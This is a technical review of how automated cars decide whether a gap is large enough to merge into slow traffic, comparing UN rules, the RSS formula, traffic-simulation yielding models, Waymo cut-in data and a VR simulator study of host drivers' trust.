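UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping applies when the system is driving and the person in the driver's seat must take over on request. Its 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023, includes lane changes. The test for a lane change limits the braking required of an approaching vehicle to 3 m/s² and requires a remaining gap of at least 1 second. It assumes that the approaching vehicle starts braking after 0.4 seconds or, in less favourable cases, 1.4 seconds.

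In June 2026, the World Forum approved a broader set of rules, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. They include a draft UN Regulation No. 185. The United Nations (2026) issued a notice on 30 July under which the draft counts as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

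The new framework relies less on fixed formulas. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the parallel global technical regulation, describes that regulation's approach as "safety assurance", in which the manufacturer must show that the system is safe. The draft UN regulation also has a requirement about unreasonable disruption to traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a proposed revision to the guidance on that requirement, under which normal interaction "may technically require other road users" to do something. This seems to allow an automated vehicle to merge even if the host driver has to ease off slightly, but it doesn't specify a distance.

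### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Its safe distance between a vehicle and the one in front is:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. At a merge, v_r is the speed of the host vehicle and v_f is the speed of the merging vehicle once it is in front. The formula describes a bad case in which the merging vehicle brakes as hard as possible, at b_max, while the host vehicle accelerates at a for the response time ρ and then brakes at b_min, the minimum braking expected under the rules of a driver in that position. The first three terms give the distance the host vehicle covers before it stops, and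 the last gives the distance the merging vehicle covers.

The safe distance applies only when the vehicles are also too close sideways, so two cars can drive side by side in separate lanes, but a merging vehicle needs the full distance once it moves across. RSS also has a rule against reckless cut-ins, so a vehicle that enters with less than the safe distance is responsible for the resulting danger.

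The RSS safe distance depends heavily on the parameters. At 25 m/s, with a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the host vehicle and 8 m/s² for the merging vehicle, it is 78 m. If the host vehicle does not accelerate and both vehicles brake equally hard, it falls to 25 m. Knowing that a car complies with RSS therefore reveals little about its gaps unless the parameters are also known.

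### The thresholds compared

| Source | Value | Unit | Speed range | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goto and Eder | 2 | metres | 4.4 m/s | Start a merge in a slow column |
| Junction rule cited by Mertens and colleagues | About 4 to merge, 6 to cross | seconds | Starting from rest | Predict whether a side-road driver will go |
| Tang and Hu | τ + v_u/α behind, v/α ahead | seconds | Motorway entry | Leave time to react and stop |
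| Davis | 2hv + D for the whole gap | metres | 33 to 38 m/s | Preserve following distances in a platoon lane |
| UN Regulation No. 79 | S_critical behind | metres | Approaching vehicle up to 130 km/h | Limit the host vehicle's braking to 3 m/s² |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | As above, with 0.4 or 1.4 s before braking | metres | Motorway speeds, including congestion | Same limit, with the system driving |
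| RSS | d_min | metres | Any | Avoid a collision even if the vehicle in front brakes hard |

The next table gives the lag gap that the merging vehicle would need under each rule in the same three situations, using the parameters above. For Davis's rule, it leaves out the safety margin, which is part of D.

| Rule | Both vehicles at 4.4 m/s | Both at 25 m/s | Host at 25 m/s, merging vehicle at 20 m/s |
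|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 2 m | 2 m | 2 m | 2 m |
| Fixed 4 s | 17.6 m | 100 m | 100 m |
| Tang and Hu | 6.8 m | 103 m | 103 m |
| Davis | 4.4 m | 25 m | 37.5 m |
| UN Regulation No. 79 | 4.4 m | 25 m | 26.2 m |
| UN Regulation No. 157, with 1.4 s | 4.4 m | 25 m | 31.2 m |
| RSS | 9.3 m | 78 m | 92 m |

In the last column, the UN Regulation No. 79 figure is the sum of 2 m for the 0.4 seconds before braking, 4.2 m for the braking itself and 20 m for the one-second gap that must remain afterwards. The RSS figure for the same vehicles is more than three times as long. The UN formula assumes that the merging vehicle keeps going at 20 m/s, whereas RSS allows for it braking as hard as it can straight after entering. Tang and Hu's lag gap is the same in the last two columns because their formula does not include the merging vehicle's speed.

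The first column shows how these thresholds apply to a 4.5 m car and the 10 m gap in Goto and Eder's scenario. The UN distance of 4.4 m behind the car would leave 1.1 m in front of it. Tang and Hu's lag gap plus the length of the car is 11.3 m, and the RSS distance plus the car is 13.8 m, so both exceed the 10 m gap even without a lead gap. Davis's minimum for the whole gap is 16.3 m. Of these thresholds, only the fixed 2 m one would let the car enter the original gap with more than about a metre in front.

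### Three meanings of "enough"

A single threshold is often used to decide whether the car fits, whether the driver behind can brake in time, and whether that driver will find the merge acceptable. The same gap can meet some of these conditions and fail others.

Whether the car fits depends on length and clearance. The space it needs does not change with speed, except for the margin for measurement and steering errors, so a fixed distance such as 2 m is a sensible check.

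Whether the host driver can brake in time depends on speed. If both vehicles travel at the same speed and can brake equally hard, the gap in seconds is the longest response time that still avoids a collision. At 4.4 m/s (16 km/h), a 2 m lag gap gives the host driver 0.45 seconds to start braking if the merging car stops suddenly. A driver with a 1-second response time would hit it at full speed. At 25 m/s, the same gap gives the driver 0.08 seconds, which is too short for even an extremely alert driver to respond.

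None of the formulas directly measures whether the host driver finds the merge acceptable. A limit on braking is a rough substitute. Davis cites a lane-changing model called MOBIL, which requires that the driver behind need not brake harder than 2 m/s². The UN limit is 3 m/s², and a driver could easily stay within it and still resent having to slow down. Critical gaps measured at junctions are not much help either, because they describe the gap an entering driver will accept rather than how much the other driver is willing to yield.

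Acceptability also depends on circumstances missing from the table. Goto and Eder cite earlier research in which people expected automated vehicles to merge into smaller gaps when the situation was urgent. A 5 m gap behind a merging car may therefore seem reasonable near where the lane closes but pushy 200 m earlier. None of the thresholds above varies with the length of lane remaining.

### A small threshold in slow traffic

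The practical argument for a small threshold is that large gaps are rare in slow traffic. In a column with gaps of 10 m, a car that required the RSS distance at both ends would need about 23 m, so it could merge only if another driver made room. Excessive caution may also be risky. Peng and colleagues report that companies testing automated vehicles in California filed 105 crash reports in 2019, over 2.85 million miles. Most of the crashes were minor, and in most of them another driver had hit the automated vehicle from behind or from the side. Peng and colleagues suspect that some of these vehicles were too cautious, although the reports do not show that larger gap thresholds caused the crashes.

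The merging vehicle can also reduce the danger by braking gently. Suppose it enters 2 m ahead of the host vehicle at 4.4 m/s and then slows at 2 m/s². If the host driver reacts after 1 second and brakes at 8 m/s², the gap shrinks to no less than about 0.7 m.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) offers some precedent for not fixing a safety distance at low speed. Its rules for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h let the manufacturer specify the distance. But a car park is an easier setting than a motorway entry, and the manufacturer must still show that the car avoids collisions and gives way at merging areas.

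The main argument against a small threshold is that the gap can shrink during the merge. In the six seconds that Goto and Eder's car needs to move across, a host vehicle travelling only 0.33 m/s (1.2 km/h) faster closes a 2 m lag gap. The software therefore has to keep measuring the gap throughout the merge and be ready to steer the car back.

Gentle braking is not always possible either. If the leading vehicle stops suddenly, the merging vehicle must too, and the host driver again has less than half a second. Measurement errors also matter more. To help their model cope with imperfect data, Mertens and colleagues trained it with random errors added to the distance of the approaching vehicle, with a standard deviation of 2 m. Errors of that size would make a 2 m threshold almost meaningless, so a car that uses that threshold needs much more accurate measurements at close range.

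On balance, 2 m is defensible as a test of whether the car fits, but it needs a second test that depends on speed. The Intelligent Driver Model, a standard model of how drivers follow one another, combines the two. As Mertens and colleagues set it out, the desired distance is:

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here s₀ is a minimum distance in metres, v is the speed of the vehicle behind, T is a following time, and Δv is how fast that vehicle is closing in. The constants a and b are its maximum acceleration and deceleration. The model describes following rather than merging, but a threshold of the same form would work across a range of speeds. With s₀ at 2 m and T at 1 second, two vehicles travelling at the same speed would need a gap of 6.4 m at 4.4 m/s and 27 m at 25 m/s.

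In the slow column, a merging car that used this rule for the lag gap and kept 2 m in front would need a gap of 12.9 m. The host driver would have to drop back by about 3 m to let it in.

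## What it means for the host vehicle to yield or refuse

The host vehicle yields when it enlarges the gap, or keeps it open, so that the merging vehicle can enter ahead of it. This definition depends on movement because sensors can measure movement but not the host driver's intentions. The gap changes at a rate equal to the difference between two speeds:

change in gap per second = speed of leading vehicle − speed of host vehicle

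A host driver can yield without braking. If the leading vehicle speeds up by 0.5 m/s and the host driver keeps the same speed, the gap grows by half a metre every second. A driver who always stays close to the car in front may close a gap without having seen the merging vehicle. To judge whether a host driver is responding to the merging vehicle, the software has to compare the host vehicle's movement with ordinary car-following.

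A driver refuses to yield when they notice the merging vehicle but do not make room for it. A driver who has not noticed the vehicle leaves the gap just as small, but may still yield later.

### Four responses that look alike

The gap may stay too small because the host driver has not noticed the merging vehicle, is holding speed on purpose, is speeding up to close the gap, or began to yield and then stopped. The table shows how the 10 m gap in Goto and Eder's column would change in each of these cases, and if the driver yielded. The leading vehicle stays at 4.4 m/s, and the host driver brakes or accelerates gently, at 0.5 m/s².

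| Host driver | Gap after 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | After 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has not noticed | 10 m | 10 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| Holds speed on purpose | 10 m | 10 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| Speeds up | 9.75 m | 9 m | 7.75 m | 6 m |
| Yields | 10.25 m | 11 m | 12.25 m | 14 m |
| Brakes for 2 s, then accelerates | 10.25 m | 11 m | 11.75 m | 12 m |

The gap alone cannot show whether a driver has failed to notice the merging vehicle or is holding speed on purpose. The difference may show when the merging vehicle does something an attentive driver would react to, such as edging towards the lane marking. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic*, assume that the driver behind can recognise the intention to merge once a front wheel crosses the marking, and that the intention is usually unclear before then. But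 a lack of reaction is weak evidence of inattention, because a driver who is determined not to yield will not react either.

A driver who speeds up is easier to identify. Speed gives an earlier warning than distance, because after one second the host vehicle is already 0.5 m/s faster than the leading vehicle, but the gap has shrunk by only 25 cm. After about 2.5 seconds, the gap is down to 8.5 m, the minimum for a 4.5 m car with 2 m of clearance at each end.

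The driver who begins to yield and then stops yielding is the most likely to mislead the software. For two seconds, this driver behaves exactly like one who yields. When the driver starts to accelerate again, the gap keeps growing for another two seconds because the host vehicle is still slower than the leading vehicle. Software that tracked only the distance would still record a growing gap after the driver had stopped yielding. The change appears first in the host vehicle's acceleration, then in its speed, and last in the gap. Goto and Eder's car takes six seconds to move across, so it could start while the gap was growing and still be between lanes when the gap began to shrink.

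Software can also combine such signs into a running estimate of how cooperative a driver is, as Kruse, Yel and colleagues (2022) do.

In real traffic, many drivers who refuse seem to do so by holding their speed. Wang and colleagues analysed 1,077 merges filmed from above at a congested motorway entry in China. They called 288 of them "rude" because a main-lane car that started behind the merging car ended up directly ahead of it, and the other 789 "courteous" because the order did not change. In the rude merges, the main-lane car typically kept a nearly constant speed as the merging car slowed down, and the main-lane car accelerated only after it had passed. The next driver back then slowed to let the merging car in.

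The merging car used more of its lane when the driver behind passed it. It travelled 27.5 m between first touching the marking and being halfway across, compared with 18.4 m when the driver behind gave way. Every merge in the data eventually succeeded, so the figures do not cover what happens to a car that nobody lets in.

### Free, cooperative and forced lane changes

Traffic simulations have to represent yielding explicitly, or vehicles get stuck at busy entries. Lee describes how Hidas dealt with this in two simulators. In the 2002 version, a vehicle that needs to change lanes first checks whether it can do so in the existing traffic. If it cannot, the program simulates whether a driver in the target lane will be courteous, and the vehicle changes lanes only if that courtesy makes it possible. The 2005 version distinguishes between free, cooperative and forced lane changes, and sets minimum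 gaps that depend on the speed, acceleration and deceleration of the merging vehicle and the vehicle behind it.

In a free lane change, the gap is large enough from the start and the host driver does not have to do anything. The ordinary gap rule describes this situation.

In a cooperative lane change, the gap is too small at first. The host driver starts to follow the merging vehicle as though it were already in the lane, while the merging vehicle starts to follow the leading vehicle. This opens the gap, and the merging vehicle moves into it. The gap rule still applies to the gap that the host driver has created. In an earlier, 1999 version of the model, the simulated driver's aggressiveness determines whether this happens.

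In a forced lane change, the merging vehicle enters before there is enough room, so the host driver has to slow down. The gap at entry matters less than how hard the host driver can brake and whether they will brake in time.

In a cooperative lane change, the host driver widens the gap before the merging car crosses the lane marking, whereas in a forced one the driver widens it afterwards. Under the speed-dependent rule at the end of the last section, a car entering the 10 m gap would need the host vehicle to drop back by about 3 m. An observer can tell the two kinds of merge apart from a recording, but a car about to force its way in has to predict the braking that would make the merge safe.

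Similar categories are useful on city streets. *Modeling Vehicle Interactions during Lane-Changing Behavior on Arterial Streets* (2010) used video of a busy street in Gainesville, Florida, to distinguish free, forced and "competitive/cooperative" lane changes. In the last category, the outcome depends on whether the following driver cooperates.

### Normal, courtesy and forced merging

Researchers at MIT divide merges in much the same way, into normal, courtesy and forced merging. Their models use recorded traffic to estimate how each type changes the gap a driver will accept.

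Ahmed's 1999 model treats forced merging as a separate process, which NPTEL's course notes *Microscopic Traffic Flow Modeling* describe step by step. A driver who intends to merge in front of another vehicle tries to establish the right of way. If this succeeds, the driver begins to move across gradually, which can take from under a second to a few seconds. If it fails, the driver keeps assessing the traffic and communicating with the other driver, and tries again a moment later. The driver is more likely to start a forced merge when there is more clear space beyond the length of the vehicle.

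Lee instead combined all three types into a single critical gap. The data came from cameras above two Californian motorways and covered 540 merging vehicles on Interstate 80 and 374 on US-101. Traffic on Interstate 80 averaged 4.6 m/s, close to the speed of Goto and Eder's simulated column. Drivers there entered gaps averaging 9.9 m in front of the merging vehicle and 11.3 m behind it. Including the vehicle, the total gap was about 26 m, more than twice the length of the gaps in the simulated column.

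For a typical driver on Interstate 80, Lee's estimates give this median critical lag gap in metres:

critical lag gap = exp(0.379 + 0.179 max(0, Δv) + 0.091 min(0, Δv) + 0.161D + 0.077 max(0, a))

Here Δv is the host vehicle's speed minus the merging vehicle's speed, D is the length of lane remaining in tens of metres, and a is the host vehicle's acceleration. Lee uses the remaining lane length to represent forced merging. When both vehicles travel at the same constant speed, the critical lag gap is 7.3 m with 100 m of lane left, 3.3 m with 50 m left and 1.5 m at the end of the lane.

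Lee uses the host vehicle's acceleration to represent courtesy, reasoning that a merging driver who sees the host vehicle braking will accept a smaller gap. But the formula counts only positive acceleration, so it raises the critical gap when the host vehicle accelerates and does not lower it when the host vehicle brakes to yield. An acceleration of 1 m/s² raises the critical gap by 8 percent, but this effect is doubtful because its t-statistic is 0.81, and a value of about 2 is usually needed to rule out chance.

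Evidence of yielding is clearer in the speed difference between the host and merging vehicles. In Lee's best-fitting model of both motorways together, the critical lag gap is 21 percent smaller if the host vehicle is 1 m/s slower than the merging vehicle and 30 percent larger if it is 1 m/s faster, and both effects are statistically significant. However, a slower vehicle behind is less dangerous whatever its driver intends, so this does not prove that merging drivers recognise courtesy.

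Lee also tested the Interstate 80 model in a traffic simulator, where it produced merging times close to those observed on the road. With a conventional gap rule based only on relative speeds, simulated vehicles took more than 100 seconds to merge, far longer than real vehicles took.

Lee's formula still does not identify which kind of merge a driver is attempting. Choudhury (2007), in *Modeling driving decisions with latent plans*, treats the kind of merge as a hidden plan. The driver chooses a plan before merging and may change it, for example in response to neighbouring drivers' actions. Observers see only whether the driver merges at each moment, so the model infers the plan from the sequence of actions. The plan at one moment affects the plan at the next, and the gap the driver will accept depends on the plan.

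In an invented example, a merging driver has a 70 percent chance of still looking for a normal gap, a 20 percent chance of relying on courtesy and a 10 percent chance of forcing a way in. If the chances of accepting a particular gap under these plans are 5, 40 and 60 percent, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 17.5 percent. A model with a single critical gap could produce the same total, but it could not predict how the merging driver's behaviour would change if the host driver started to brake.

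In *Modeling Acceleration Decisions for Freeway Merges*, Choudhury, Ramanujam and Ben-Akiva (2009) added drivers' choices of which gap to aim for and how to accelerate towards it. They estimated all parts of the model together from the Interstate 80 data and checked the resulting simulation against traffic on US-101. According to Kusuma (2020), they found that accepted gaps differed significantly between normal, courtesy and forced merges. An average of accepted gaps at a congested entry therefore mixes gaps drivers found, gaps others made for them and gaps they forced.

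### Who goes first is a joint outcome

The MIT models describe the merging driver's decision and treat the host vehicle's movement as given. In a real merge, each driver reacts to the other. Siebinga (2024), in *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic*, criticises what he calls the one-way interaction assumption, in which the modelled driver responds to surroundings that do not respond in turn.

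Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, put two people into the same merge. Nine pairs of volunteers watched the road from above on separate screens and could not see or hear each other. Each controlled the accelerator and brake of one car, but not the steering. The two roads joined at a single point, and neither driver had priority. The researchers told the drivers to keep their initial speed of about 10 m/s but avoid a collision. A crash paused the session for 20 seconds.

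Each car began in a 50 m tunnel, where the drivers could see both cars but not control them. They gained control once both cars had left the tunnel, with about 50 m to go. In every trial, the cars would have collided if neither driver had acted. The researchers varied the speed difference and the projected headway, which is how far ahead one car would be at the merge point if both kept their speed. Each pair of drivers drove each of the 11 combinations 10 times, and only 28 of the 990 total trials ended in a collision.

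The starting positions and speeds largely determined who went first. In five of the ten conditions that gave one driver an advantage, the same side won in every trial without a collision, whichever pair was driving. In a sixth there was one exception, and in the other four a large majority of trials went the same way. When neither driver had an advantage, the results were close to even. The researchers summarised the results in a logit model:

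P(left driver first) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.32 − 1.15h + 3.41Δv))

Here h is the left car's projected headway in metres, and Δv is how much faster it starts than the other car, in m/s. With a 4 m headway and equal speeds, the left driver goes first about 99 percent of the time. If the left car has the same headway but starts 0.8 m/s faster, the figure falls to about 82 percent, because a faster car with the same projected headway starts further back. If the two cars are due to arrive together, the slower one is nearly 4 m ahead when the drivers take control, and its driver usually stays ahead.

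These results make it risky to infer a driver's character from the outcome of a merge. Siebinga and colleagues make this point about Wang and colleagues' labels. A "rude" driver who passed a merging car may have been in a position from which almost anyone would have passed. Recorded traffic does not control for starting positions, so researchers can mistake their effect for a difference in manners.

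In most trials, one driver accelerated and the other braked to avoid a collision as soon as they gained control, which suggests that they already had compatible ideas about who should go first. Some pairs divided the speed adjustments unevenly, and in one pair the left driver made nearly all of them. The same merging order can therefore result from one driver yielding, the other speeding up, or both.

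The experiment also gives some idea of how soon a merge is settled. The researchers measured the time until the cars would no longer collide if both kept their current speed. In their fitted model, this takes about 1.6 seconds when neither car has an advantage, and about 0.6 seconds when the driver who goes first has a 4 m projected headway. Drivers usually held one level of acceleration or braking for a while and then switched abruptly to another, so a sudden change in acceleration is a useful sign that a driver has made a new decision.

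The times may be longer on a real road, because the view from above made speeds easier to judge and each volunteer had 110 trials to get used to the same partner. The results also do not show how drivers behave when they have legal priority, as the host driver normally does at a motorway entry.

### Plans, signals and perceived risk

A second paper by Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*, proposes how two drivers reach such an outcome without speaking. Each simulated driver plans to hold one level of acceleration for the next six seconds. The car's movements communicate this plan to the other driver, who uses them to form a belief about where the car will be.

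The belief is a range of possible positions. It starts from the average acceleration of the other car over the last four seconds, and it becomes less certain if that acceleration has varied:

variance of expected acceleration = (a_c / 3)² + variance of remembered accelerations

The constant a_c is the highest comfortable acceleration, set at 1 m/s². If the host driver has braked steadily at 0.5 m/s² for four seconds, the merging driver expects the same braking to continue, with a standard deviation of 0.33 m/s². If the host driver has braked for two seconds and then accelerated for two, the merging driver expects no acceleration on average, and the standard deviation rises to 0.60 m/s². A host driver who starts to yield and then speeds up again therefore cancels the signal and is harder to predict than one who held speed.

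The simulated driver compares the plan with the belief and calculates the probability of a collision, which is the perceived risk. If this risk rises above an upper limit, the driver makes a new plan. For the 18 volunteers, the base value of this limit ranged from 0.49 to 0.74. The driver with the lower limit tends to act first, which lets the other driver continue as before. The model also adjusts the limits for the cars' relative positions and speeds, because a driver who is behind usually has more reason to act.

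Once the risk has stayed below a lower limit for 1.6 seconds, the driver treats the conflict as resolved and returns to the preferred speed. This suggests that a host driver might also stop yielding when the merging vehicle hesitates and slows down. The risk then falls, and the host driver may speed up again, assuming that the other vehicle will merge behind.

Siebinga and colleagues ran the model through the same 990 trials. It produced 29 collisions, compared with 28 for the human drivers, and a mean gap of 4.8 m at the merge point, compared with 4.5 m. It also reproduced the uneven division of work within pairs. This agreement is only partly independent evidence, because they chose ten parameters by hand and tuned some of them to the human data. But they fitted the individual risk limits only to each driver's speed change in the first second, so the later parts of each trial are a fairer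 test.

Human and simulated drivers both sometimes sent confusing signals. Some human drivers braked briefly, then accelerated and went first. In one condition, a simulated driver came to a complete stop in two trials out of ten. It had first accelerated, which made the other driver brake, and then changed its plan and braked as well. With both cars slowing down, stopping was the only safe option. No human driver stopped completely, but some misunderstandings between human drivers ended in collisions. An automated car that starts to merge, hesitates and starts again could similarly confuse a host driver who was willing to yield.

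### When the automated car is the host

People may treat an automated car differently because of how they expect it to react. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines this in recordings from Waymo's automated cars in American cities. The study covers human drivers moving in ahead of the automated car, which is the host vehicle, so it doesn't show whether people make space for an automated car.

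The researchers searched 25,906 recordings, each about nine seconds long, for cars that changed lanes in front of another vehicle. They found 706 cases in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in front of human drivers nearby. In each case, they measured the lag gap at the moment the car crossed into the lane.

| Lag gap at entry | In front of the Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
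| Under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |

The median gap was about 2 m shorter in front of the Waymo car. The difference persisted when the researchers compared only cases in which the host vehicle was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, with a median of 7.51 m in front of the Waymo car, compared with 9.25 m. Gaps in front of the Waymo car were concentrated between 5 and 10 m, with fewer at both extremes. A greater willingness to cut in close would not by itself explain this pattern, because it should also have made gaps under 5 m more common.

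Alhuraish and colleagues propose two explanations for the shorter median, which could both be true. The first is that drivers exploit the automated car, taking gaps they would not take from a person because they expect it to yield. The researchers cite a field experiment by Soni and others, who found that people accepted smaller gaps with an automated vehicle and attributed this to its defensive driving. The second explanation is that drivers have correctly judged that the car brakes smoothly and reliably, so a shorter gap in front of it is no more dangerous than a longer one in front of a human driver.

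Drivers who cut in front of the Waymo car had a larger speed difference, with a median of 6.9 km/h compared with 3.8 km/h. The researchers call this a higher closing speed and treat it as evidence of exploitation, but it is at least as consistent with sensible judgement. The speed difference is the entering car's speed minus the host vehicle's, and in 91.4 percent of the Waymo cases the entering car was travelling at least as fast as the Waymo car. Most of these drivers were pulling away, which makes a short gap safer.

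The Waymo car made more room than human drivers did after another car entered, slowing by a median of 2.4 km/h in the first two seconds, compared with 1.4 km/h for human drivers. The Waymo car's slowdown amounts to an average deceleration of about 0.3 m/s², well below the 3 m/s² limit in the UN rules. This shows that the Waymo car yielded after the entry, but not that the other driver had relied on it to do so.

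The recordings cannot show which explanation is right, because they contain no information about what drivers intended or whether they recognised the car as automated. They also include only completed cut-ins, and the gaps drivers accept depend partly on the gaps available, as they do at junctions. If the Waymo car keeps a steadier following distance than people do, cars that cut in ahead of it will tend to leave gaps similar to one another, even if their drivers treat every host vehicle alike. The researchers acknowledge that the car's following distance may have affected the result.

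The distance measurements are also inconsistent. For the Waymo cases, the median smallest distance during the lane change is 12.1 m, although it should not be larger than the median distance at entry, which is 7.58 m. The difference is about one car length, so one figure may be measured between the vehicles' centres and the other between their bumpers. Until this is explained, the comparison between the two groups is more reliable than the exact distances.

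An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the host vehicle's appearance and braking independently. If drivers accepted shorter gaps in front of any car that looked automated, however it braked, that would suggest they were relying on its reputation. If they did so only after seeing it brake smoothly, they would be judging its behaviour. The distinction also matters when the automated car is trying to merge, because a driver who expects it to give way in any contest has less reason to make room for it than one who merely trusts its brakes.

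## A simulator experiment in which drivers could refuse to make room

In their 2023 experiment, Goto and Eder put volunteers in the host vehicle and let them decide whether to make room for an automated car. They mainly wanted to know which behaviour leads a host driver to trust a merging vehicle. Because the volunteers could refuse, the experiment also gives some evidence of when a gap rule leaves an automated car unable to merge.

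The 25 volunteers, aged 21 to 65, came from the university community in Bristol and had been driving for about 18 years on average. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and used a steering wheel and pedals to drive in CARLA, an open-source simulator for developing automated vehicles. They drove in the slow column, 10 m behind the leading vehicle. A session lasted about 30 minutes and included 12 merges in random order. After each merge, the volunteer rated how clear the car's intention was, how cooperative and how reasonable its behaviour was, whether its timing was right, and how much they trusted it. All ratings except timing ran from 0 to 10.

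### The automated car's program

The car followed the same sequence in every merge:

1. It approaches in the left lane and matches the leading vehicle's speed. At this point it is close to the host vehicle, in the middle of the gap, or close to the leading vehicle.
2. It switches on its indicator.
3. If it is close to the leading vehicle, it waits for 1 or 3 seconds and then brakes to create a safe distance in front. It then accelerates back to the leading vehicle's speed.
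4. It checks the gap against the 2 m minimum.
5. If the gap passes, it changes lanes in about 6 seconds.
6. If the host driver does not leave enough room, it slows down near the lane closing point, lets the host vehicle pass and merges behind it.

Goto and Eder tested six versions of the behaviour, each on a 100 m and a 200 m merging lane.

| Scenario | Starting position | Braking | Wait after signalling |
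|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Close to the host vehicle | None | None |
| 2 | In the middle | None | None |
| 3 | Close to the leading vehicle | 2.0 m/s² | 1 s |
| 4 | Close to the leading vehicle | 2.0 m/s² | 3 s |
| 5 | Close to the leading vehicle | 0.5 m/s² | 1 s |
| 6 | Close to the leading vehicle | 0.5 m/s² | 3 s |

The paper does not specify how far from the lane closing point the car abandons the merge, how hard it brakes when it does, or whether it checks for a gap behind the host vehicle before entering there. It is also unclear whether the car keeps measuring the gap during the six seconds of the lane change.

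It is also unclear whether the 2 m applies at each end of the car, which affects what counts as a refusal. If it does, a 4.5 m car in the middle of the 10 m gap can merge at once unless the host driver closes up. A car that starts 1 m ahead of the host vehicle has 4.5 m to spare in front, but the program does not move it forward, so the host driver has to drop back another metre. Whether a driver who simply holds the 10 m distance shuts the car out would therefore depend on where the car starts.

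Goto and Eder write that the car in the middle starts to move across once the host driver has made enough room. This suggests that the original gap did not pass the check. If so, either the check required more than 2 m at each end or the car was longer than 4.5 m.

### When drivers refused

The merge failed significantly more often when the car started close to the host vehicle than when it started close to the leading vehicle. Goto and Eder counted a merge as failed if the host driver did not give way and the car ended up behind the host vehicle. They used McNemar's test, which compares two yes-or-no outcomes from the same people and counts only those whose outcome changed. They therefore recommend that an automated car wait in the middle of the gap or nearer the leading vehicle.

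Volunteers found the car's intention about equally clear from all three positions (p = 0.886). The ratings do not support the study's prediction that a car near the leading vehicle would be easier to notice, which was based on drivers seeing movement ahead of them more readily than at the edge of their view.

A simpler explanation is that the host driver had to make more room when the car started further back. In the example above, the driver has to drop back by a metre to let in a car that starts close to the host vehicle. A car that starts 1 m behind the leading vehicle can drop back by 2 m on its own, which leaves 3 m in front and 2.5 m behind, so the host driver only has to keep the gap open. The failure rate may therefore have been higher because drivers had to make more room, even if they were equally willing to make it. An experiment could separate the two explanations by using starting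 positions that all require the same movement from the host vehicle.

### Position, braking and delay

Starting position alone had no significant effect on trust either (p = 0.355, on the 200 m lane), but this is fairly weak evidence that position does not matter. The published p-values are consistent with an analysis that treated the 150 ratings as independent, although 25 people gave six each. Some people rate everything high and others rate everything low. Comparing each person's ratings with one another would have removed that variation and might have revealed an effect.

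Volunteers rated the car as more cooperative and trusted it more when it braked at 0.5 m/s² than at 2.0 m/s². If the car has to drop back by 2 m and then accelerates as hard as it braked, the maneuver takes two seconds with hard braking, and the car's speed falls from 4.4 to 2.4 m/s. With gentle braking it takes four seconds, but the speed falls only to 3.4 m/s. The host driver then sees the car beside them drop back at no more than 1 m/s, compared with 2 m/s under hard braking.

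Goto and Eder report p-values of 0.005 for cooperativeness and 0.013 for trust from a test on 25 people, but their test statistics would give about 0.009 and 0.018 for that number of people. The published values fit 100 pairs of ratings, the number they would have if they had counted four pairs from each volunteer as independent. Four pairs from one person are weaker evidence than one pair from each of four people, but the effect is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold either way.

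When the car braked gently, volunteers trusted it significantly less if it waited 3 seconds after signalling than if it waited 1 second. Scenario 5, which combined gentle braking with the 1-second wait, was the only version they trusted significantly more than the car that started close to the host vehicle.

Goto and Eder had predicted that host drivers would be more tolerant of hard braking in the short lane, since they could see that the car was running out of road. They based this on *Manual Drivers' Evaluation of Automated Merging Behavior in Dense Traffic* (Potzy, Feinauer and colleagues, 2019), a test-track study in which 39 people judged an automated car that merged in front of them at various headways. In a second part, the participants triggered the merge themselves at the moment they expected it. They required less headway both where the lane narrowed and at higher speeds. They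 preferred an efficient merge that made other traffic react as little as possible, and keeping the official safety distance was not decisive.

The prediction was wrong. Trust in the hard-braking car did not differ significantly on the short lane. Trust in the gently braking car fell on the short lane, whether it waited 1 second or 3, and volunteers also found the version with the longer wait less reasonable there. Under the assumptions above, that version takes 7 seconds from signalling to being ready to merge and uses 29 m of road, more than a quarter of the short lane. The quickest version, with hard braking after 1 second, takes 3 seconds and 11 m. Goto and Eder conclude that a car with little lane left should start from the middle of the gap, where it does not need to brake, and go as soon as there is room. This fits the preference for efficiency on the test track.

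### Whether trust gets the car in

Goto and Eder break down failed merges by starting position, but not by braking or waiting time. Their advice to brake gently and promptly is therefore based on ratings, and it is still unknown whether more drivers would let in a car that brakes this way.

An earlier track study, *Communication strategies for automated merging in dense traffic* (Potzy, Feuerbach and Bengler, 2019), gives some reason for doubt. An automated car announced its lane changes to 40 people in different ways. The indicator was important, but strong braking towards the target gap also influenced how people processed the announcement and whether they cooperated. Moving sideways within the lane beforehand was less important. Hard braking may make a car's intention more obvious but also make the car seem less considerate, although in Goto and Eder's simulator it did not make the intention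 clearer.

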